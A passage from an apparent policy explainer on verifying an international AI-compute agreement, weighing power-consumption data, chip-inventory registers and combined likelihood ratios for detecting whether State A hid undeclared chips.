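**Power data.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling bring the total to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, State A's 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts, or about 60 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. Another 13,300 chips in the same building would raise the load to about 47 megawatts, and the electricity company would almost certainly notice. Power data is much less useful if State B alleges that the same chips ran faster, because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the useful arithmetic it does. Ansari adds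 that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate.

If a tamper-detecting meter signs its readings with an elliptic-curve key, the break that lets a forger rewrite the workload log could also let them rewrite the power data. The electricity company's own accounts, or daily readings recorded in the same tree as the chip reports, would be better corroboration.

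**Chip inventories.** A register that tracks each chip from factory to destruction would show whether State A could have owned another 13,300. Ansari points out that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, which makes a register practical for now. The register can't account for smuggled chips or chips State A bought before it began, and State B may distrust a register that relies on manufacturers in a rival country.

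Corroboration is most useful when each check would fail for a different reason. Suppose a violator had a 25% chance of showing clean power data and a one in three chance of showing a clean inventory, which give ratios of 4 and 3. If the checks are independent, multiplying these by the unrenewed record's 3.3 gives a combined ratio of 40, which turns even odds into a 98% probability of compliance. But if State A hid smuggled chips in a second building, both checks at the declared site would come out clean because the chips were elsewhere. The combined ratio could then be as low as 13, and the probability 93%. State B would learn more by searching for a second building than by adding another meter at the declared site. Ansari mentions infrared imaging, which can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations, as they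 already do with nuclear weapons.
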